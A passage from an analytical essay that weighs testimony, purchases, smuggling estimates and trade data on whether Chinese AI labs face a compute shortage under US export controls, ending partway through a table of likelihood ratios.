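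Tencent was more confident about the longer term. Mitchell said the company had signed the long-term contracts it wanted and its cash spending would stay near its peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Lau expected Chinese suppliers to catch up, according to Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026). Lau's record on chips gives some reason to treat these forecasts with caution. In May 2025 he thought Tencent's stock of chips would last for several generations of models, but within 18 months the company had spent heavily on compute and he was warning of a delay. He may have judged the stock correctly but underestimated how much compute Tencent would soon want.

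### Alibaba's warning and its chip business

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors on the November 2026 call that the rule on rented compute would affect the next year's products and services. Ganglani reported that Wu said growth in cloud revenue could slow to between 30% and 45% before recovering to 50% or more by 2028. Alibaba's AI and cloud revenue had just grown by 53%, so the lower end of that range would be a considerable slowdown. A chief executive has little reason to invent a slowdown, except perhaps to set a target that is easier to beat.

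Wu was more upbeat about T-Head, Alibaba's chip division, and said its progress was ahead of expectations. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so in praising its chips Wu was also promoting shares the company hopes to sell. His statement that the chips can already train very large models therefore deserves less trust than his warning about cloud growth.

Wu added that once T-Head was making enough chips, Alibaba would be "in a better position to control and pace" the development of its models. This implies that in November 2026 Alibaba could not fully set that pace itself. The admission is more credible because Wu made it while praising his company's chips.

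Some of the delay stems from Alibaba's own decisions. At AGI-Next, Lin recalled that the company's chip team had asked him in 2021 what AI models would look like in three years, because it needed three years to bring out a chip. He couldn't say, and the two teams barely understood each other. Lin said he deeply regretted not pushing them harder.

Mitchell saw no effect on Tencent's cloud business, while Wu expected slower growth at Alibaba's. Both could be right, because the two businesses may depend on rented foreign chips to different degrees. Neither company's call alone is enough to support a conclusion about Chinese cloud companies as a whole.

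Zhipu and MiniMax also had to disclose their risks to investors in their listing prospectuses. Any warning there about chip supply deserves as little weight as the risk warnings in Nvidia's filings. A company's reported compute spending would deserve more weight, since auditors can check it against invoices.

The threat of punishment seems to have made the executives more specific, but they still described a shortage. On stage, Lin spoke of a gap of 10 to 100 times and gave odds for the whole country. On the calls, Lau and Wu spoke about the next model and the next year's growth, which investors can check later. Lin and Lau both said their companies could serve customers while their researchers went short of compute. Lau's agreement makes that claim considerably stronger, because he would have preferred not to announce a delay.

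### Unnamed sources on Moonshot and Zhipu

On 26 November 2026, Reuters reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the American restrictions were slowing two of China's best AI startups. 陳 (2026) summarised the report for a Taiwanese news site in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*.

According to those sources, Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed that date. Limits on compute could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents the compute it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. If it lost its overseas compute, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, and the next, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027.

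Readers can't check what an unnamed source knows or stands to gain. The sources could be employees who want an excuse for a late model, investors preparing others for a delay, or people who rent out data centres in Southeast Asia and want Washington to drop the rule. Reuters knows who they are and would damage its reputation by publishing fabrications, so the report deserves some trust, but the sources themselves lose almost nothing if they are wrong.

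Neither company replied to Reuters. Zhipu has public shareholders, so it would have had good reason to deny a false story about its flagship model. Its silence therefore counts slightly in favour of the report, and more than Moonshot's does.

Zhipu's delay had already happened, if the sources were right about the planned date, but American restrictions on compute can hardly have caused it. The rule on rented compute took effect only on 19 November, and existing data centres had 90 days to comply. One of the sources gave a different reason, that American labs were getting better at preventing distillation. This explanation is more credible because an insider looking for an excuse would more naturally blame a foreign government than admit that the company had relied on its rivals' models. It suggests that in November Zhipu was held up partly by a shortage of training data.

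The distillation claim has some outside support from Anthropic, an interested party. In September, Anthropic announced that it had observed nearly 200 million conversations with its Claude models that looked like distillation, and it named Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba. Reuters's sources added that Moonshot had turned to models from Google and Meta because it was finding it harder to get training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's. In July, Moonshot had denied that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation and credited its own improvements to the model's design. The sources' account makes that denial harder to believe, though it doesn't prove the denial false.

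Moonshot's delay, by contrast, was still a forecast. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so at that pace its next major model wasn't due until January 2027. The forecast also depended on Moonshot losing its overseas compute, and it had reportedly begun to rent more in Europe and planned to discuss training on Chinese chips.

The Information reported that Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. This claim is easier to check than a prediction about 2027, which nobody can contradict yet, because a cancelled deal involves a supplier and usually some paperwork, so other people could contradict a false report.

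Suppose a reader gives Kimi K4 a 50% chance of coming out at least six months late. A report like this might appear 50% of the time if such a delay is coming and 20% of the time if it isn't, since people also leak worst cases that never happen. The reader should then be about 71% confident of a delay that long. Lau's public warning about Hunyuan, eight days earlier, supports the idea that the rule slows training in China. But Reuters's sources had probably heard the warning, so the two together are weaker evidence than two fully independent accounts would be.

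Meanwhile, Zhipu released a stopgap model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. Zhipu built it on an existing model with about 750 billion parameters and said a new design made it as good as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If independent tests confirm this, the delay of the 3-trillion-parameter model will have set Zhipu back less than it seems.

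## What purchases, rationing and trade figures show

In November 2025 Tencent told analysts that it had enough GPUs. Within a year it had reportedly agreed to pay about $7 billion to use another company's chips. Executives often lose nothing by misstating their company's needs, but the company loses money if it acts on a mistaken view of them, so its actions can confirm or contradict what its executives say.

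The head of a lab with plenty of chips might complain of a shortage to get help from Beijing, but would be unlikely to turn away paying customers to make the complaint convincing. An order that the buyer can cancel, however, is little more of a commitment than a remark. Some expensive acts, such as renting more computers, are normal for any growing AI company, so it helps to ask whether a similar company with unrestricted access to chips would have done the same.

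### Turning customers away

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers on 19 July. The company said demand over the previous 48 hours had nearly reached its capacity, according to Shen's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (2026). Existing subscribers kept their access, and Moonshot promised to admit new ones in batches as it added chips.

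Moonshot had something to gain from the announcement, since being too popular is good advertising. But it also gave up revenue in the week when the most people wanted to pay. Users had also noticed that K3 ran more slowly than the best American models.

A surge in demand can also overwhelm a company that has unrestricted access to chips. OpenAI stopped taking new ChatGPT Plus subscribers for about a month in late 2023, when no export rule limited what it could buy. No lab keeps enough spare chips for its busiest weekend, because they would earn nothing for the rest of the year. As an invented example, a lab with a hit model might have to pause subscriptions 60% of the time if it were short of compute and 30% of the time if it weren't. A pause would then have a likelihood ratio of 2 and should raise a reader's belief in a shortage from 50% to 67%. A pause of several months would be much stronger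 evidence, since a lab that can rent any chip on the market can usually add capacity sooner.

Even a long pause would be evidence only about inference, because Moonshot had already trained K3. It planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, after which other companies could run it for customers.

DeepSeek raised its prices in August 2026. In May Liang had expected demand, not compute, to limit its revenue from business customers. A company limited by demand has more reason to cut prices, so the rise is slight evidence of a shortage of inference compute. But DeepSeek was also talking to investors about a second funding round in August, and higher prices might have improved the revenue it could show them. A company with spare chips might also have raised prices if it thought customers would pay.

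### Paying more for less

When a company buys a poor substitute for a chip, the price it pays sets a minimum on what the compute is worth to it. Suppose it pays $10,000 each for cards that do a quarter of the work of a $30,000 chip it cannot legally buy. It needs four cards, costing $40,000, to match one chip, so it must value that much compute at $40,000 or more. Had it been able to buy the chip, it would have saved $10,000.

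ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million Nvidia RTX PRO 5500s, with a list price of over $35 billion, according to a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The RTX PRO 5500 is a workstation graphics card weak enough to meet US export limits. Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, adds that the companies want the cards mainly for inference. In 2025 Chinese companies avoided a similar Nvidia card, the RTX 6000D, because it cost too much for what it did. Nvidia has since discontinued the RTX 6000D, and its price in China has reportedly doubled.

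The doubled price is better evidence of a shortage than the orders are. Buyers who thought the card was poor value now pay twice as much for it, so they probably have fewer alternatives or a greater need. Another possible explanation is that Nvidia stopped making the card, which would have raised its price somewhat even if other chips were plentiful.

The orders probably exaggerate demand by a lot. Chinese companies together have ordered more than six million RTX PRO 5500s, at least twice as many as Nvidia can make for the whole world in 2027. Nvidia has told some customers to expect 5 to 10% of their orders. A buyer who needs 100,000 cards and expects to receive a tenth of its order will ask for a million. If every buyer reasoned this way, the real demand would be for 300,000 to 600,000 cards. The padding is still evidence of scarcity, because buyers don't pad orders for things they can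 easily get, but the six million figure doesn't measure how severe the scarcity is.

A smaller order deserves more trust. On 13 October, Shenzhen-listed Tansun Technology told its shareholders that it would buy 20,000 of the cards and warned that deliveries could be late or fall short. The shortfall may be large, since Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) reports that Chinese companies expect only tens of thousands of cards in total by early 2027, about 1% of what they ordered.

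Nvidia gains from reports of huge unfilled orders, because they suggest how much business the export controls cost it. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) covers the company's complaint about the rules, but the rules allow the RTX PRO 5500. Kwon attributes the expected shortage of these cards to Nvidia's plan to use much of its manufacturing capacity at TSMC for Rubin, its next generation of data-centre chips. The controls help explain why Chinese companies want to run AI models on workstation cards, but not the expected shortage.

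Orders were a poor guide earlier in the year as well. According to the Institute for Progress, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated in November that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China. That estimate was probably too low, because days later Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed chips, which would be 80,000 at $30,000 each. Either way, China received a small fraction of what its companies had ordered, partly because of US and Chinese government restrictions.

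Purchases of smuggled chips are harder to explain away than testimony because the buyers have spent money. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) says that smuggled chips may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In one case, chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. Middlemen charge more to cover their risk, but that doesn't explain why buyers agree to pay it. Even buyers who only want to avoid rewriting their software must value Nvidia's chips at well above the American price.

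### Renting chips abroad

Dina (2026), in *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*, relays a Financial Times report that Tencent will use about 100,000 advanced chips in Oracle's data centres in South-East Asia for five years. Tencent is paying about 30% of the $7 billion deal in advance. Its cash flow had turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time in more than a decade.

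The price of Tencent's reported $7 billion deal for 100,000 of Oracle's AI chips doesn't suggest that Tencent is paying a premium for compute it can't get in China. Spread over every hour of five years, it comes to about $1.60 per chip per hour, which *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, 2026) puts at 43% below the usual rate for renting an H100. A large customer that commits for five years and pays early would expect a discount. Neither company has confirmed the deal or said which chips it covers, according to *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent* (Patrizio, 2026), so it's hard to tell how good a bargain Tencent got.

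Tencent accepted the risk that Washington would cut off its access to the leased chips. Six weeks after the report, the US announced its rule on rented compute, and Tencent then said it was leaving some contracts it had already paid for. Leasing alone doesn't show a shortage, since American companies also lease chips from Oracle, and a company with foreign customers may want computers near them. But Tencent's executives said new compute would go first to training larger Hunyuan models, which doesn't need to happen near customers. Tencent would have had little reason to risk losing access if it could have bought the same chips at home, so the lease is good evidence that it wanted more compute for training than it could get in China.

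Moonshot reportedly uses about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba, whose own Qwen researchers were complaining of a shortage. This arrangement alone is weak evidence that Moonshot is short of compute, because startups everywhere rent from large cloud companies instead of building data centres. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald summarises, Moonshot also rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, they are stronger evidence than the Alibaba arrangement, because a lab that could easily rent such servers from an established supplier would be unlikely to go to a drone distributor.

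### How many chips China makes

China Money Network, a news service that covers Chinese investment, reported in October 2026 that the supply of Chinese AI chips would reach 3.5 million that year, including about one million made abroad, while demand would exceed five million. On these figures, Chinese suppliers would fall short by at least 1.5 million chips, or 30% of demand. Without the chips made abroad, they would fall short by half.

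Neither number measures compute. The supply figure counts a weak inference chip the same as Huawei's best, and the demand figure depends on price and may include padded orders. The report also looks like a hasty summary, since it gives 2023 as the year demand is expected to pass 10 million.

Huawei's 910C does about a third as many operations per second as Nvidia's B200, according to specifications collected in the Epoch AI article *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). If all 3.5 million Chinese chips were as good as the 910C, which is a generous assumption, they would equal roughly 1.2 million B200s.

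Estimates of Huawei's output differ mainly because people count different things. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that Huawei made 200,000 of its 910B chips in 2024. SemiAnalysis put its shipments of all Ascend chips at 507,000 that year and 805,000 in 2025. The higher figures include chips built from the smuggled TSMC dies, and SemiAnalysis says Huawei's output would have been much lower without those dies. The higher figures are the better guide to what Chinese labs could buy in those years, but they are too high as an estimate of what China can make by itself.

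Blablová and Rahman identify two obstacles to higher output and wider use of Huawei's chips. Less than half of the chips made by Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, reportedly work, compared with about 90% at TSMC, because export controls keep SMIC from buying the best equipment. Developers also complain that Huawei's software crashes and is badly documented. Of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, more than 90% were trained on Western hardware. But labs could legally buy good Nvidia chips for most of that period, so this reflects their preference for Western hardware more than a shortage.

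The same article supports part of Huang's case. The best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018, but only three times as fast by mid-2025. The people who wrote it had no chips to sell, and readers can check most of the specifications themselves. Rahman has since joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, but that gives little reason to doubt the article's figures on chip speed. The article's age is a bigger weakness, because China's output of AI chips reportedly more than doubled in 2026.

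### Servers that reach China by way of Malaysia

Nanos and colleagues base their claim that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China partly on private sources and partly on public trade statistics, which they call "infallible". They first note that China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Chinese customs records where a server was made, while Taiwanese customs records where it is going, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears in Taiwan's figures as an export to Malaysia and in China's as an import from Taiwan.

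The mismatch shows that Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries, but not that they contain restricted chips. Legal goods that pass through a foreign warehouse produce the same mismatch, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The ratio of 75 is also a poor guide to quantity, because it would be just as high if Taiwan shipped $1 million of servers directly and China recorded $75 million.

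They next calculate an average price by dividing the value of servers from Malaysia and Indonesia by the number of units. The average is $350,000 to $450,000, and it rose sharply in 2026. Ordinary servers cost far less. If an AI server costs $500,000 and an ordinary one $20,000, an average of $400,000 would mean that AI servers make up about 79% of the units and 99% of the value. Ordinary servers can therefore explain some of the mismatch with Taiwan but very little of the trade's value.

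The price argument could still fail if a customs "unit" is sometimes a whole rack of ordinary machines, or if the recorded quantities are wrong. Licensed H200s are a less likely explanation. They have to pass through the United States for testing, so they might widen the mismatch with Taiwan but shouldn't raise the price of servers from Malaysia.

Nanos and colleagues conclude that at least $11 billion of this trade took place in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that would buy 27,500 servers. With eight chips per server and 1.5 kilowatts per chip, their 220,000 chips would draw about a third of a gigawatt. The public figures for 2026 therefore account for less than a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. Earlier years, other routes or the firm's private data must account for the rest. The firm believes that re-exports from the United States are the largest source, but it gives the details only to subscribers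 of its data service, so it gains if readers find the public part striking enough to pay for the rest.

Trade data also support the Malaysian route. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The Taiwanese origin of many servers can't easily explain this gap, because China would record those as imports from Taiwan, which would lower its figure for Malaysia. But Malaysian-made servers shipped through Singapore or Hong Kong could produce the same gap, so the data are consistent with smuggling but don't prove it.

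Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said that a server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was one it had shipped to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). This account suits Gigabyte because it puts the blame on someone further down the supply chain. Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million worth of AI servers falsely declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Statistics on server trade would miss a shipment like that, so they can understate smuggling as well as overstate it.

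Malaysia keeps many of the servers it imports. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached nearly $1.9 billion in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier. The increase probably reflects both Malaysia's growth as a data centre hub and shipments passing through on their way to China.

### Counting smuggled chips from court cases

Epoch AI estimated smuggling without using trade statistics. It listed the alleged cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which came to the equivalent of almost 300,000 Nvidia H100s. It then allowed for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected cases. It made a second estimate from the number of dealers in China's grey market and how much each one sells. The combined estimate had a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute, with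 a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central assumption, based partly on studies of tax evasion, is that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of all smuggling. If they find half, the estimate falls by half.

Two cases also make up about 90% of the alleged total. In one, prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Super Micro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed them on to China. The indictment specifies $510 million of servers that reached China, though it also says that most of the $2.5 billion worth were diverted there. Grunewald checks this claim against data-centre capacity. The servers reportedly went to a Bangkok company and would need more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

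The other case is Megaspeed, which had imported 136,000 chips. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of them. After Epoch AI published its estimate, Nvidia said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. However, Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, and two of those said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Removing Megaspeed would cut Epoch AI's list of alleged cases by about 40%.

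Earlier estimates were fairly close to Epoch AI's, but they are not independent of it. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents started from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the same method. Grunewald, who believes smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's compute, co-wrote the 2024 estimate.

| Source | Estimate | What it counts |
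|---|---|---|
| Kondi | $13.4 million, 2023–2025 | Shipments whose records name restricted chips |
| Juniewicz | about $3 billion, 2024–2025 | The gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade |
| Nanos and colleagues | at least $11 billion, 2026 | Server trade at prices that suggest AI chips |
| Epoch AI | 660,000 H100-equivalents to the end of 2025 | Smuggled chips, detected and undetected |
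| Nanos and colleagues | more than 1.5 gigawatts to late 2026 | Restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China |

The smallest figure comes from *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a study for C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates illicit trade. The study traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and separately found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about half a year. Kondi counted only chips named in the documents, and smugglers have good reason not to name them. Her total is close to a proven minimum, so it doesn't contradict the larger estimates, but it shows how much of them is inferred.

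The largest estimate is the least certain. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* translated 1.5 gigawatts into as many as 1.5 million chips, at one kilowatt each. At 1.5 kilowatts each, the total would be one million. If half of that million were the newer Blackwells, the whole group would equal roughly 1.6 million H100s. That is the top of Epoch AI's range, although SemiAnalysis's figure covers most of an additional year. A reader can be confident that smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China, but not that they moved more than a million.

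### Which claims survive

This evidence undermines Huang's former denials of diversion more than any other testimony. Indictments, grey-market prices and several countries' trade records all point to large-scale smuggling, and it is hard to think of a single mistake that would explain them all.

The evidence also counts against his claim of "plenty of compute." Companies with plenty of compute would not pay double for a card they had rejected as overpriced, or pay a premium for smuggled chips. Sacks's remark that the Chinese were "rejecting our chips" may have been right about the government, but Chinese companies were trying to buy far more than Nvidia could deliver.

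Huang was also probably wrong in the other direction when he said that the United States had a hundred times more compute than anywhere else. Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents was about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's, which implies roughly 2 million for China and 22 million for the world. Even if America owned every AI chip outside China, it would have had only about ten times as much compute as China at the end of 2025. A leading American lab could still have twenty times as much as DeepSeek, because China's compute is spread over many companies.

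Tencent's lease casts doubt on its statement in November 2025 that it had enough GPUs, or at least shows that this was no longer true within a year. The lease also makes Lau's later warning about slower training more credible, because Tencent had put billions of dollars into the overseas compute that the new rule threatened.

Supporters of strict controls are right that Chinese companies want more American chips than they can get. But the evidence of diversion makes it harder for them to infer the size of the shortage from the text of the rules. If Grunewald is right, Chinese-made chips and legal imports account for little more than half of China's compute.

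## Where the witnesses disagree, and what their statements add up to

Chinese AI companies want more chips than they can get, but so do American ones. The witnesses disagree about whether Chinese labs are worse off than their rivals, whether they lack chips or the money to buy them, and how much the US government is to blame.

### American labs are short too

On Google's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, chief executive Sundar Pichai said, "We've been supply constrained even as we've been ramping up our capacity", according to CRN's *Google CEO On Being ‘Supply Constrained’*. In April 2026 he told analysts that Google was "compute constrained in the near term" (Alphabet's own transcript, *2026 Q1 Earnings Call*, 2026) and would have earned more from its cloud business if it could have met demand.

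Pichai had a reason to say this, because unmet demand suggests to shareholders that Google's heavy spending will pay off. But other American labs had the same problem. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because its servers couldn't keep up. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce it.

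Researchers inside American companies compete for compute as well. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a pioneering AI researcher. Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026) report in *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* that less than two years later he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and that he soon left for OpenAI. Alibaba's Qwen staff made much the same complaint in March 2026. Because a team can lose compute to another project even at Google, such complaints are weak evidence of a national shortage.

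When nearly every lab complains of a compute shortage, one lab's complaint is weak evidence that it has less compute than its rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab would complain 90% of the time if it had far less compute than its rivals and 80% of the time if it had as much. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so a listener who thought it 50% likely that the lab was far behind should raise that to only 53% after hearing the complaint.

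Comparisons and numbers deserve more weight than general statements that a lab needs more compute. A lab with as much compute as its rivals might well say it needed more, but it would be unlikely to tell investors it had a twentieth as much, as Liang did. Lin Junyang's estimate that American compute was 10 to 100 times "ours" is vaguer but still informative, because Pichai could not have said the same about Google.

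### Chips or money

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected capital investments of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. China Money Network reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were on course for about $104 billion, which is about a seventh as much.

The revenue gap between American and Chinese AI startups is even wider. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $100 billion in August, and that of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot at little more than $2 billion, though the Chinese figure is based partly on rumour.

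These figures show that Chinese companies spend less, but not why. A lab is short of money if, given another $1 billion, it could buy chips at the usual price and train a better model. If it would have to pay double or leave the money in the bank, it is short of chips to buy. A rich lab that cannot spend its cash on chips is therefore evidence of a chip shortage. A poor lab's lack of compute tells an outsider very little about export controls, because the lab may just lack the money to buy more.

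In late 2025, Tencent came close to being a rich lab with money it couldn't spend. Its capital spending fell although it had plenty of cash, and it blamed changes in supply. But this can also happen without export controls. Fitzgerald noted that Microsoft cut its 2026 budget by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

Microsoft's cut was less than 3% of its budget, though, and Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four American companies together spent about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, over 80% more than in an average quarter of 2024. Worldwide scarcity may have delayed some of Tencent's purchases, but it doesn't explain why Tencent's spending fell while the American companies' spending rose. The US restriction on the H20, and then China's refusal to let the chip in, are more likely causes.

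Unspent cash doesn't by itself show that a lab can't buy chips. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, in October 2026 Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, but it had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) concluded from Anthropic's plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading labs' growth. In *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*, Ma (2026) reported a growing worry that there might not be enough capital for every American company's plans.

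Money had begun to matter more to the large Chinese companies by the summer of 2026. According to Huxiu, Tencent and Alibaba together invested about 120 billion yuan (nearly $18 billion) in AI in one quarter, and Alibaba planned to raise 80 billion Hong Kong dollars by selling new shares.

Chinese startups have so far found investors despite their low revenue. Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion in 2026, and Huxiu notes that investors value the leading Chinese labs at higher multiples of revenue than OpenAI or Anthropic. In the short run, chip supply probably limited DeepSeek more than money did.

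Even if Washington had dropped every restriction, DeepSeek's whole first funding round would not have been enough to match Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure for three months. The round raised about $7.4 billion, while Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

A shortage of chips can also cause a shortage of money. When Moonshot stopped accepting subscribers in July 2026, it lost revenue that could have paid for more compute. But Huxiu gives two other reasons for the Chinese labs' low revenue, and lifting the controls would not have removed either. Chinese customers buy less AI and can afford less, and a lab that gives away its model's weights finds it harder to charge for the model.

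### Beijing's own restrictions

According to Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026), Washington formally allowed case-by-case sales of the H200 in January 2026, but Beijing deliberately kept Chinese companies from buying it. In May, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the company didn't know whether China would allow any imports.

In July Beijing told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that each company had to say how many it needed and why, and that the total might be less than 200,000. According to Feng, companies also had to explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't do. Chinese officials feared that large imports of American chips would hold back China's own chipmakers, and also cited cybersecurity.

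Beijing's restrictions on H200s for ByteDance and Tencent were tighter than Washington's. By August the US had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000 of the chips, but only about 10,000 had reached each in mainland China. Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland and said they could ship chips to Hong Kong, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report.

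*China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Chinese companies had asked for more than twice the 200,000 chips that Beijing was considering. By a rough calculation, Beijing's refusal of 200,000 H200s would have kept out compute equal to about a tenth of what Epoch AI's figures imply China had at the end of 2025. If Chinese companies would have bought all 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock, the share would have been about a third. Companies that could use the chips in Hong Kong or further abroad lost less compute.

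These amounts are substantial, but they are only part of the shortage, because the H200 was already a compromise. The US government still refused to let China have the newer Blackwell chips, and for years it had allowed only weakened ones. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that about a million Nvidia chips legally reached China in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s. An H20 has less than a sixth of an H200's processing power, so if Chinese buyers could have spent their H20 money on half as many H200s, they would have got at least three times the power.

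China also makes too few chips of its own. The controls are part of the reason, though some witnesses treat low production as an alternative to blaming them. The controls keep the best equipment from Chinese factories and, as Blablová and Rahman point out, stop TSMC from making advanced chips for Chinese companies. But they didn't create the whole problem. A Chinese government plan identified hardware as a weak point in 2017, five years before the controls began.

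Beijing's decision to let in some H200s is good evidence that Chinese companies were short of compute, because the government prefers that they buy domestic chips. Shi Shenchang, an export control lawyer in Shanghai, told Feng and colleagues that Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon. Beijing may also have wanted to please Washington during trade talks, but it could have done that without making companies justify each purchase.

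### Claims that sit badly together

Supporters of strict controls often say that smugglers bring huge numbers of chips into China and that the controls hold Chinese labs back. Both can be true if the smuggled chips replace only some of the chips the controls keep out. Suppose China would buy 3 million advanced chips in an open market, the controls stop all legal sales, and smugglers bring in 700,000 at nearly double the price. The smuggling would be huge, but Chinese buyers would still be 2.3 million chips short. Smuggled chips do sell at high prices, which fits this account.

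But the more chips get through, the less the controls can explain a shortage of compute. If Erich Grunewald is right that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up nearly half of China's compute, Chinese labs have almost twice as much as the controls were meant to allow. A supporter can still say that the controls constrain the labs, but should not call them "highly effective", as Moolenaar did, without saying how much compute China has obtained despite them.

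Huang had the opposite problem. He said there was no evidence of diversion and later said China had plenty of compute, without reconciling the two by explaining where the chips came from. He could answer that China legally bought a million weakened Nvidia chips in 2024 and made hundreds of thousands of its own. Epoch AI estimates that about two-thirds of China's compute at the end of 2025 was not smuggled, and that this portion was equivalent to more than a million H100s. That may be "plenty" in Huang's sense of enough to build a model like Mythos.

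Huang now accepts that smuggling happens, which makes it easier for him to explain where China's compute comes from but weakens his argument. He had argued that withholding American chips was pointless because China had abundant compute. If smuggled American chips supply a third of that compute, cutting them off might achieve a good deal.

Nvidia also seems to have become more cautious about its customers. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported in November that the company had told cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. This would cost Nvidia some sales, which suggests it took the problem of Chinese access seriously. It may also have been trying to calm Congress during the Megaspeed affair, or have guessed that a rule on rented compute was coming.

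### Adding up the testimony

Bayes' rule can combine what all the witnesses have said, provided that the claims are specific enough to be true or false. The calculation below uses these versions:

- Claim 1: the leading Chinese labs have less than half as much compute as the leading American ones.
- Claim 2: with twice the compute and the same money, staff and data, they would build clearly better models.
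- Claim 3: they would have at least half as much compute again if the US had never restricted chips or chipmaking tools.

Each group gets one likelihood ratio per claim, covering its statements as a whole. The ratios are judgements. They leave out purchases, prices and trade figures so that the result depends only on what people have said.

US officials and outside analysts count as one group because they share sources, especially SemiAnalysis. Counting them separately, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would triple the final odds on claim 1 without adding much evidence.

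| Group | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.5 (1 to 2) | 0.9 (0.7 to 1.1) | 1 (0.8 to 1.3) |
| US officials and analysts | 3 (2 to 5) | 1.2 (1 to 1.5) | 1.2 (1 to 1.6) |
| American AI companies | 1.2 (1 to 1.5) | 1.5 (1.2 to 2) | 0.9 (0.8 to 1.1) |
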